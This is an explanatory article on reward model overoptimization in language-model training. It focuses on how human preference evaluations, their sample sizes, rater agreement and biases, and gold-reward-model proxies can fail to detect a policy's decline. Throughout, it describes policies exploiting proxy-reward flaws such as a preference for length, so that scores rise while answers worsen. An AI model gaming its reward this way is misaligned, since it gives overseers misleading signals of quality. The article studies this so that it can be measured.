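# How reliable are the human judgments used to show that reward model overoptimization was avoided?

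## What overoptimization is and what human raters are asked to confirm

Developers cannot ask people to judge every answer a language model gives, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The answers improve up to a point, after which they get worse by human standards while the scores keep rising. This failure is called reward model overoptimization. Researchers have proposed many mitigations, or methods to prevent or reduce it, and they often support them by showing human raters pairs of answers and counting how often each model's answer is preferred. The conclusions this count can support depend a good deal on which two models are compared.

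### From comparisons to a reward

The usual pipeline appears in full in an early experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, began with a language model that they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Labelers read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better one; the dataset grew to 64,832 comparisons. On these the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Only differences between the numbers matter. The predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is

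$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimizes the average of $-\log P$ for the summaries that labelers actually chose, which pushes their scores up relative to the rejected ones.

Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring text slightly more probable. Stiennon and colleagues ran a million such episodes. They subtracted a penalty from the score:

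$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the current policy gives the summary, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the starting model gives it. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL distance, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the kind of text in the reward model's training data.

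Best-of-n does not train the policy further. The system draws $n$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward model score, so a larger $n$ means stronger optimization. Its KL distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.6 for four draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n, both in improving answers and in making them worse. They concluded that KL distance should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

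### Why the score and the quality come apart

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the gold reward is the true standard, set by people or by a larger reward model standing in for them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can score well even on new prompts, because it has become better at earning the proxy reward. The problem is that the proxy reward is a flawed measure of the gold reward.

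Gao and colleagues work through several ways in which this can happen. The mildest is noise. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality $X$ plus independent random error $Z$, both normally distributed. Picking high-scoring answers then partly picks lucky errors, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average only

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

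points of quality. If error varies as much as quality does, half the apparent gain is real. But half a gain is still a gain, and noise of this sort can never make quality fall. For an actual decline, Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Longer answers might always have been better among the training comparisons, for instance, so that the reward model gives credit for length well past the point where length helps. Length may also merely accompany quality, because informative answers tend to run long, in which case padding raises the score and adds nothing.

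Stiennon and colleagues measured one such flaw. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Under very strong optimization, their policy wrote much stranger summaries. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". People can reject such a summary without a careful experiment. Human evaluations matter for milder cases, where the answers are still fluent but somewhat worse.

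Human judgments are an imperfect standard. Gao and colleagues note that the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want is another source of overoptimization, which their experiments leave out. A labeler may choose an answer that only appears to do what she intended, and a rater judging the finished model can make the same mistake.

### What a human evaluation looks like

Some tasks need much less human judgment. In the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, the STEP3-VL-10B developers (2026) follow the common practice of checking answers directly where a ground truth exists and using learned preference models for open-ended text. Rewarding checkable answers does not seem to replace learned preference models. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained on checkable answers had win rates of 30 to 35% in open-ended conversation, against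 61% for a policy trained on chat prompts with a reward model. Another language model did the judging.

The standard human test for open-ended answers is a blind comparison. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes a fairly large one with about 800 prompts, most of them written for the test by Cohere's annotators. A rater sees a prompt and two answers in random order, scores each answer from 1 to 5, and then judges one much better or slightly better than the other, or calls a tie. Around 65 annotators contribute to a full run. Academic checks are often smaller. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used 150 pairs, took the majority verdict of three non-expert annotators, and warned that this was not a statistically powered evaluation.

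The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins, and it depends on how ties are treated. Cohere counts a tie as half a win. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) excludes ties and reports them separately, while *DeepResearchGym* (2025) did not allow them. Suppose a model wins 45 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 30. Cohere's rule gives a win rate of 57.5%. Excluding ties leaves 75 decisive judgments and a win rate of 60%. If the raters had been required to pick a winner every time, the win rate could have been anywhere from 45% to 70%, depending on how they judged the 25 ties.

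### Three different claims

A win rate for a mitigation may support any of three claims, which deserve separate names.

*Improvement* means that the trained model beats its starting model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), for example, reports the final policy's win rate against the initial Alpaca-7B. The size of the improvement depends on which starting model is used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. That figure includes the benefit of fine-tuning on human-written answers, which came before any optimization against a reward model. Isolating the effect of the optimization requires a comparison with the fine-tuned model from which it began, and the paper also reports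 comparisons with a model of that kind.

*Advantage* means that the trained model beats one trained without the mitigation under equal optimization pressure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) made this sort of comparison between a single reward model and a group of five, using the same number of samples or PPO steps for each, but it measured the results with a gold reward model rather than human raters. Equal steps may still mean unequal pressure, because a mitigation can work simply by slowing the policy down. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty in their setup had much the same effect as stopping training early. Since a developer could stop early without any mitigation, a stricter test would also compare the mitigated model with the best earlier checkpoint of the unmitigated one.

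*No decline* means that the human win rate does not fall as optimization continues. Showing this requires judgments of several checkpoints against the same opponent. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) plots win rates against KL distance in this way, though it again uses a gold reward model as the judge. Collecting human judgments at every checkpoint multiplies the cost.

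A hypothetical training run shows how much the claims can differ. Its win rates are measured against the starting model, with no ties or sampling error.

| Training step | Proxy score, mitigated | Win rate, mitigated | Win rate, unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 64% | 65% |
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 70% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 66% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 3.0 | 60% | 64% |

Suppose also that when raters compare the mitigated and unmitigated models directly at step 4,000, they choose the mitigated model's answer 46% of the time. Researchers who tested only the final mitigated model against its starting point would find a 60% win rate and could truthfully report an improvement. But the mitigated model had been getting worse since step 2,000 while its proxy score rose, which is overoptimization by definition. Training without the mitigation would also have produced a slightly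 better model.

The other two claims can also mislead on their own. A policy that outperforms a collapsed rival may be well past its own peak, and a policy that barely changes during training will not decline but will not improve either. Saying that a method *avoided* overoptimization therefore implies that the policy did not decline over a stretch of training in which the proxy score kept rising. This is also the hardest claim to establish with human raters, because a small evaluation can easily miss a real decline.

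### Measuring agreement between raters

Raters often disagree about the same pair. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among human annotators at 60 to 75%. Percent agreement is the simplest measure: the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. It takes no account of how often they would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

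where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out verdicts at random in his or her usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented case two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 prefers mitigated | Rater 2 prefers unmitigated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers mitigated | 65 | 15 | 80 |
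| Rater 1 prefers unmitigated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 70 of the 100 pairs. But each prefers the mitigated model 80% of the time, so they would agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of pairs by chance. Kappa is $(0.70 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.06.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement, as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance from the pooled verdicts. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat "slightly better" as closer to a tie than "much better" is. For this table, $D_o$ is 0.30, $D_e$ is about 0.32, and alpha is 0.07.

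A kappa this low does not refute the win rate. Both raters favored the mitigated model four times out of five but disagreed on which prompts were the exceptions. Kappa also depends on how the verdicts are labeled. If the researchers had recorded them as "left answer" and "right answer", with each model equally often on either side, each rater would have chosen left about half the time. Chance agreement would then be 50%, and the same 70 matching verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.40. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret if readers don't know which labels the researchers used.

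Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI evaluation, distinguishes random errors, which average out over many judgments, from systematic bias, which pushes every verdict the same way. For example, two raters who always pick the longer answer would agree perfectly, and they would prefer a policy that had only learned to write more over its starting model on every prompt. New raters may share the same bias. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This makes it unlikely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it cannot rule out a weakness common to both groups.

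## How small a difference a set of human judgments can detect

A win rate comes from a sample, so it can be misleading even when the raters share no bias. If two models are equally good, 100 decisive (non-tied) judgments will split 60 to 40, or more unevenly, about 6% of the time. Every human evaluation therefore has a noise floor, the smallest true difference that it can reliably distinguish from zero.

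### The sample-size formula

The true win rate among decisive judgments is $\tfrac12 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the preference margin, so a win rate of 60% is a margin of 0.10. With $n$ independent judgments, the observed win rate has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 5 percentage points when $n$ is 100.

The usual test declares a difference when the observed win rate lies more than $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ standard errors from 50%. Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, the chance of a false alarm when the models are equal, and $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. At the customary 5% level $z$ is 1.96, so 100 judgments put the bar at about 60%. But a model whose true win rate is exactly 60% would clear that bar only half the time. To clear it with probability $1-\beta$, which statisticians call the power of the test, the true win rate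 must lie a further $z_{1-\beta}$ standard errors out:

$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}}{2\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

For 5% significance and 90% power, the two values are 1.96 and 1.28, and the formula becomes $n \approx 2.63/\delta^2$. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed.

| Decisive judgments | Observed win rate needed for significance | True win rate found with 80% power | True win rate found with 90% power |
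|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 68% | 76% | 80% |
| 50 | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 100 | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| 200 | 57% | 60% | 61% |
| 500 | 54% | 56% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 54% | 55% |

The approximation is slightly pessimistic for the smallest samples. For 30 judgments, an exact calculation gives 78% rather than 80% in the last column. Ties make the table's figures optimistic, because they leave fewer decisive judgments than pairs.

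A small study that finds a difference will probably exaggerate it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, imagined a case where 65% of people prefer one system to another. A study with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study with 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose the preferred system, so every study of that size that detects the preference overstates it by at least 7 percentage points. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, the published gains will be too large on average.

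Of the rating experiments that Card and colleagues collected from a 2019 language-processing conference, 69% used small samples of 100 items or fewer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding that only 23% of papers in the field reported any analysis of statistical significance. It also notes that better models are harder to tell apart because their outputs differ less often and in subtler ways.

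### How close real comparisons are

To use the formula, one needs a rough idea of how large preference margins usually are. Lee (2026) measured them on two public datasets in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type their own prompts and choose between the answers of two anonymous models. MT-Bench uses a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks. Lee kept the Arena pairs that had at least 200 decisive judgments and calculated how many judgments it would take to detect each margin at 90% power.

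| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model pairs | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 0.321 (26 judgments) | 0.285 (32 judgments) |
| Margin at the 10th percentile | 0.082 (395 judgments) | 0.047 (1,175 judgments) |
| Near-ties, with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 pairs (17.6%) | 3 pairs (20%) |
| Median margin among near-ties | 0.072 (506 judgments) | 0.037 (1,878 judgments) |

Most of these comparisons were easy to settle. A margin of 0.321 is a win rate of 82%, which a few dozen people can establish. The near-ties needed hundreds or thousands of judgments. Tests of a mitigation probably resemble the near-ties more than the typical comparison, since the two policies usually share a starting model and differ only in the last stage of training.

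The near-tie figures are rough because they rest on nine model pairs. When Lee resampled the pairs to see how much the results might vary, the 10th-percentile margin on MT-Bench ranged from 0.007 to 0.230. By the formula, detecting a margin in that range takes anywhere from 50 judgments to more than 50,000. The Arena pairs are also not a random selection. Lee thinks that comparisons with a clear winner attracted more votes and so were more likely to reach 200. Lee also found near-ties in 14.2% of 5,016 image comparisons and in 41% of 66 pairs of code-writing models, but accepted comparisons there with as few as ten decisive judgments. Ten votes between two equally good models will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so many of those margins are largely due to chance.

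Lee argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. For model pairs that appear in both datasets, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in Chatbot Arena as on the curated MT-Bench. The preference margins support the claim less, because the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench and near-ties were at least as common.

Lee discards ties and calls the result a best case. Raters declared ties in 11.4% of judgments for the median Arena model pair and 21.1% for the median near-tied pair, so discarding ties removes more data from close comparisons, which need the most. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model cut the 10th-percentile margin by about a fifth. Using that smaller margin in the formula overstates the number of judgments needed, because half votes also reduce the variance. The required number of decisive judgments hardly changes,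 but raters must compare more pairs of responses to reach it. At a margin of 0.05 and a tie rate of 20%, getting the required 1,051 decisive judgments takes about 1,300 pairs.

To plan a study, Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting its margin into the formula. In the worked example, one model wins 56% of 50 judgments, which implies a full study of 731. A pilot of that size is a weak guide because the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%. The full study might need fewer than 70 judgments, or there might be no difference to find. Researchers would do better to decide which difference matters and calculate the sample size from that.

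### Whether a better choice of prompts can help

If some prompts reveal more than others, an evaluator might hope to save judgments by concentrating on those. Lee proves a limit on this strategy. Suppose prompts come in several types, where type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the intended mix and has its own margin $\delta_i$. A judgment on type $i$ supplies an amount of information roughly proportional to $\delta_i^2$, and the total signal in the mix is

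$$\mu_2 = \sum_i w_i \delta_i^2$$

The evaluator has $B$ judgments and uses $N_i$ of them on type $i$. In the worst case, all the signal is in the type sampled least relative to its share $w_i$. The information collected is then proportional to $\mu_2$ times the smallest value of $N_i/w_i$. Because the $N_i$ add up to $B$ and the shares add up to 1, that value is at most $B$, and it equals $B$ only when the evaluator samples each type in proportion to its share. For every allocation, the chance of a false alarm plus the worst-case chance of a miss is at least $\tfrac12 e^{-CB\mu_2}$, where $C$ is a constant. Proportional sampling achieves this rate, though possibly with a different constant.

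This guarantee is for the worst case, and an evaluator who can find out which types hold the signal may do better. Lee also analyzes a two-stage scheme that tries every type briefly and then concentrates on the promising ones. In theory, it helps when a few types hold most of the signal. On recorded Arena votes, it brought no gain on average. On MT-Bench, it raised the mean power across the 15 pairs from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still far too low to be useful.

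*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that chooses prompts one at a time. It uses a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference, then reweights the results to represent the original mix of prompts. The paper proves that perfect predictions would reduce the number of judgments needed whenever preferences vary by prompt. With real predictions, its best method needed fewer judgments than random sampling in 57 to 59% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from a method with no advantage.

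Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' stopping rule may be more useful in practice, because it lets researchers check the results as votes arrive. An ordinary test is valid only if the sample size is fixed beforehand, and stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant makes false alarms more common. Their rule keeps a running score that starts at 1. In a simple version with a fixed bet, the score rises by 20% whenever the favored model wins and falls by 20% whenever it loses. If the models are equal, the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. Running one score for each model keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5% or less, however often the researchers look. If the true win rate is 60%, the winning score takes roughly 185 judgments on average to reach 40, although an unlucky run takes much longer. A fixed sample with 90% power would need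 263 judgments.

### What rater error does to the margin

So far $\delta$ has been the margin in the verdicts that raters actually give. Careless or confused raters make it smaller than the true margin. Suppose that each pair has a better answer, and that a rater picks the wrong one with probability $e$, whichever model wrote it. The recorded win rate is then

$$\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)(1-e) + \left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)e = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\,\delta$$

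so the margin shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, and the required sample grows by $1/(1-2e)^2$. If raters get 25% of pairs wrong, the margin halves and the sample quadruples. A true win rate of 60% shows up as 55%, and the number of judgments needed to detect it rises from 263 to 1,051. With an error rate of 40%, the sample must be 25 times as large.

An error rate of 25% is plausible. Two raters who each made independent errors at that rate would agree on 62.5% of pairs, within the 60 to 75% that Coste and colleagues consider typical. Some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, though, and those pairs have no single right answer.

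Margins estimated from human votes already include this loss. Lee's Arena margins come from real visitors' verdicts, including their mistakes, so anyone who uses them to plan a similar study does not need to multiply the sample by four again. The correction applies when the assumed margin describes the true quality of the answers. A reader can also apply it in reverse to find how large a true difference a published study could have detected. With 100 judgments, the recorded win rate must be about 66% for the study to have 90% power. If raters err on a quarter of the pairs, that corresponds to a true win rate of 82%. At the same error rate, a study with 30 judgments could not reach 90% power even if one model's answers were better every time.

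Having three people judge each pair and taking the majority verdict reduces the error rate from 25% to about 16%, but triples the cost per pair. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes 1,051 prompts with one judgment each, or about 556 prompts and 1,668 judgments with majority voting. If prompts are cheap and many independent raters are available, one judgment per prompt is the better use of the money.

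### Why more prompts cannot make up for too few raters

The comparison changes when the same few people do all the judging. One rater may like a terse style and another may care mostly about tone, so each has a personal win rate for the mitigated model. Let $\sigma_R$ be the standard deviation of those personal win rates across the population of possible raters. If $R$ raters give $n$ judgments between them, each on a different prompt, the variance of the overall win rate is approximately

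$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{1}{4n}$$

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook gives the general version of this formula, which also divides the variance between raters only by the number of raters.

Card and colleagues give a rough idea of how large $\sigma_R$ might be. They fitted models to several large sets of human ratings and chose representative values for the standard deviation, across raters, of the gap each rater sees between two systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.04 in their low-variance setting and 0.11 in their high-variance one. These values are for ratings rather than win rates, so the table below, which assumes a $\sigma_R$ of 8 points, is only an illustration. It shows the smallest true win rates that a study would detect with 90% power.

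| Raters | 300 judgments | 1,000 judgments | Unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 65% |
| 10 | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 30 | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| No variation between raters | 59% | 55% | 50% |

Even if three raters judged an unlimited number of prompts, the smallest win rate they could detect would be 65%, about the same as with 100 independent judgments. This is optimistic because it assumes that the researchers know $\sigma_R$. If they must estimate it from the three raters' individual win rates, the significance threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.3 standard errors. These limits matter for claims about human preference in general, but not for claims about what those three raters prefer.

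Card and colleagues simulated the most common design in the conference papers they surveyed, which used three workers and 100 items. It lacked adequate power to detect differences between systems smaller than about 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. This result assumes high variance, which they found typical of most of their datasets.

More recent work shows how much a standard analysis can miss. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) estimated that the smallest sufficient budget ranged from 200 to 20,000 ratings across seven datasets, but it assumed that the ratings of different items were independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used safety ratings from 123 people, who had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, to simulate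 two models. One matched the raters' labels, and the other had 30% of its labels randomly altered. They then asked when a test would find the altered model worse.

The researchers ran the simulation twice, once with new raters drawn for each conversation and once with the same raters throughout, as in a real study. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the *p*-value (the chance of so large a difference arising by luck) was 0.019 with new raters and 0.045 with the same ones. When the researchers altered only 20% of the labels, the test with new raters reached significance at 25,000 ratings. With the same raters, it had not reached significance at 50,000, the largest number they tried. In a second dataset, where the same people rated comments in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Pairwise preferences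 may behave differently from safety labels, so these ratios can't be used as a correction elsewhere. But ignoring who gave each rating can make a result look far more certain than it is.

Lee derives a similar ceiling. If any two judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ of them carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. A correlation of only 0.001 caps the total at the equivalent of 1,000 independent judgments, just short of the 1,051 needed for a margin of 0.05. Lee reports negligible correlation in the Arena data. But Lee looked only for correlation between judgments of the same prompt, and more than 99.9% of prompts had a single judgment for a given pair of models. The check did not group judgments by rater, so it cannot show that rater variation is harmless.

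### Why "no significant decline" is not enough

Researchers might conclude that a mitigation prevented any decline because they found no significant difference between a late checkpoint and the best earlier one. If the late checkpoint is in fact worse, a study with few judgments is more likely than a larger one to produce this result, which is the one the researchers want. For example, if the late checkpoint would win only 45% of decisive judgments, a test with 100 judgments would miss the decline about 83% of the time.

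A difference between two checkpoints is even harder to detect when each is compared with a common opponent, because both win rates contain sampling error. In the previous section's hypothetical training run, the mitigated model's win rate against the starting model fell from 70% to 60%. With 100 judgments at each checkpoint, on separate prompts, researchers would miss that fall about two times in three. Detecting it with 90% power takes about 470 judgments at each checkpoint.

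A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researchers state in advance the largest decline they would accept, say 5 points, and claim success only if the data rule out anything worse. In a direct comparison, the whole 95% confidence interval for the late checkpoint's win rate must then lie above 45%. If the checkpoints are truly equal, the sample that gives a 90% chance of success is

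$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}050$$

Suppose the late checkpoint wins 510 of 1,051 decisive judgments, or 48.5%. The interval runs from 45.5% to 51.5%, which rules out a fall of 5 points. If it wins 50 of 100, the interval runs from 40% to 60%, which does not rule out a 5-point fall. With 100 judgments, the late checkpoint would have to win about 55% to show that it was not 5 points worse. If its true win rate is 48%, the required sample rises to about 2,900.

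Researchers who run such a test should use a separate set of judgments to pick the best earlier checkpoint, since the highest score in a noisy comparison is probably due partly to chance. They should also keep comparing later checkpoints with that one, rather than with their immediate predecessors, because a series of declines that are each small enough to pass the test could add up to a large one.

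Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Meta ran a test of this kind in *TextSeal* to try to show that a hidden statistical watermark did not affect the quality of a model's text. They collected 6,000 comparisons in five languages, with three annotators for each, and tested for equivalence by trying to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Their measure was the net win rate, which is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, including ties. It was +0.38% for the watermarked text, with a 90% interval from −0.6% to +1.4%, so the test succeeded.

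The 1,000 Arabic comparisons show how the two kinds of test can give different results. Annotators preferred the watermarked text 201 times and the ordinary text 181 times, which is not a significant difference ($p = 0.33$). But the equivalence test narrowly failed because the interval extended to 5.2% in favor of the watermarked text, so a one-sided test for a decline would have passed.

Ties also make a 5-point limit less strict. Only 1,263 of the 6,000 majority verdicts named a winner, so a net loss of 5 points would mean that the watermarked text won just 38% of those decisive verdicts. It actually won 50.9% of them, so this did not matter here. But a less favorable result could have passed the test even if the decisive verdicts clearly favored the unwatermarked text.

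Rater error pulls every win rate toward 50%. This hides real differences in an ordinary test, but in a non-inferiority test it favors researchers who hope to show that quality did not decline. If raters err on a quarter of pairs, a late checkpoint with a true win rate of 42% will appear to win 46%, inside the 5-point limit. With 1,050 judgments, a study whose raters chose at random would pass the test 90% of the time, regardless of the true win rate. A convincing study therefore also needs evidence that its raters can detect a decline, for example from mixing in answers from a checkpoint known to be worse.

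### Noise and systematic bias

Collecting more judgments averages out the noise from raters' random mistakes. These mistakes still shrink the measured margin between two models, but a large enough sample will identify the better one as long as raters are right more often than wrong. A systematic bias can make the worse model appear better however large the sample is. If the bias adds $b$ to a model's win rate, which would otherwise be $\tfrac12+\delta$, the observed rate approaches $\tfrac12+\delta+b$ as the number of judgments grows.

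Suppose a late checkpoint would win 42% of comparisons on content alone, but it writes longer answers, and the raters' preference for length adds 6 points. With 100 judgments, the interval around the expected 48% is roughly 38% to 58%, and careful researchers would call the result inconclusive. With 3,000 judgments, the interval narrows to roughly 46% to 50%. The late checkpoint then passes the non-inferiority test despite a true decline of 8 points, because the larger sample reduces random error but leaves the length bias in place.

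Good design can turn some biases into noise. If raters favor whichever answer comes first, showing each model first half the time cancels the advantage. If they pick the first answer regardless of content on a fifth of pairs, the margin still shrinks by a fifth, and the sample must grow by about 56% to detect it. Swapping positions does not remove a preference for longer answers, because those come mostly from one of the two models.

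## Human-rated and simulated curves of overoptimization

Showing that human ratings do not decline as a policy is optimized requires people to rate it at several levels of optimization, and few studies have done this. Most research on overoptimization uses a gold reward model instead, so its conclusions about human preference depend on how closely that model's scores match human ratings.

### Curves rated by people

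Stiennon and colleagues produced the best-known human-rated curve. They trained several summarization policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose with light optimization but fell with heavier optimization, even as the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The garbled gymnastics summary quoted earlier came from the far end of this range, at a KL distance of about 250.

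The paper shows the decline in a plot, with error bars of one standard error, but the text doesn't give the size of the decline or the number of judgments. Three of the policies, at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, also supplied training data for the next reward model, including 981, 215 and 208 comparisons with human-written summaries. These may not be the judgments in the plot, but if the plot uses similar numbers of judgments, its standard errors are between 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points. With about 210 judgments for each of two policies, their win rates would have to differ by about 16 points for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. An evaluation of that size can reveal a collapse but cannot show exactly where the decline began.

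The labelers could also have changed their standards during the project. To check, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the same supervised model and the human-written summaries in most batches. The preference rate in these comparisons stayed roughly constant, so a shift in standards is an unlikely explanation for a large fall in preference for a model's summaries.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) documented their human evaluation more fully in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 example answers, paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers it gave to another 10,000 instructions, and trained a reward model on those comparisons. They then optimized against that reward model with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. Crowdworkers compared the resulting models' answers with those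 of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. Evaluating one model cost $242, or about $0.30 a judgment.

Win rates rose with the reward model's score up to a point and then fell. PPO performed best after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run, and best-of-n at around 16 draws. The best PPO policy won 55.1% of its comparisons, while the model it started from won 44.3%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the improvement is clear. The later decline again appears only in a plot. If the judgments of two checkpoints are treated as independent, a fall would have to be about 8 points to have a 90% chance of being detected. Using the same instructions for both checkpoints could make somewhat smaller falls detectable.

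Part of the PPO policy's decline may reflect shorter answers rather than worse ones. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the policy's answers shrank from an average of 683 characters at step 40 to 496 at step 200. Shorter answers cannot explain the best-of-n result, because those answers kept getting longer as the number of draws rose from 16 to 128.

### Why a gold reward model replaced the raters

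Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how overoptimization depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of training data, which required many curves. They explain that estimating each preference rate accurately takes many expensive labels, and even more when effects are small. They therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

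Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The results fitted two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimization shrinks it, though the values differ between the two methods. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gain shrank more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000 draws with good accuracy. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

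Human evaluation could not have produced curves this precise at a reasonable cost. But the curves describe the gold model's preferences, and they leave out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the results might not transfer because reward models are correlated. In their experiments, both the gold model and the proxies were built on GPT-3 models. If a proxy shares a weakness with the gold model, a policy can exploit it and raise both scores while its answers get worse, so the gold curve would show too little overoptimization.

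### How many judgments a decline near the peak requires

The best-of-n formula shows why small effects are such a problem for human raters. Its peak is at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$, and moving a further distance $x$ past the peak loses

$$R(d^*) - R(d^*+x) = \beta x^2$$

The formula that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability of preference, known as the Bradley-Terry model, converts this loss into a win rate. For a small difference $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is about $\tfrac12 + z/4$. In a direct comparison, the peak policy therefore beats the later one by a preference margin of about

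$$\delta \approx \frac{\beta x^2}{4}$$

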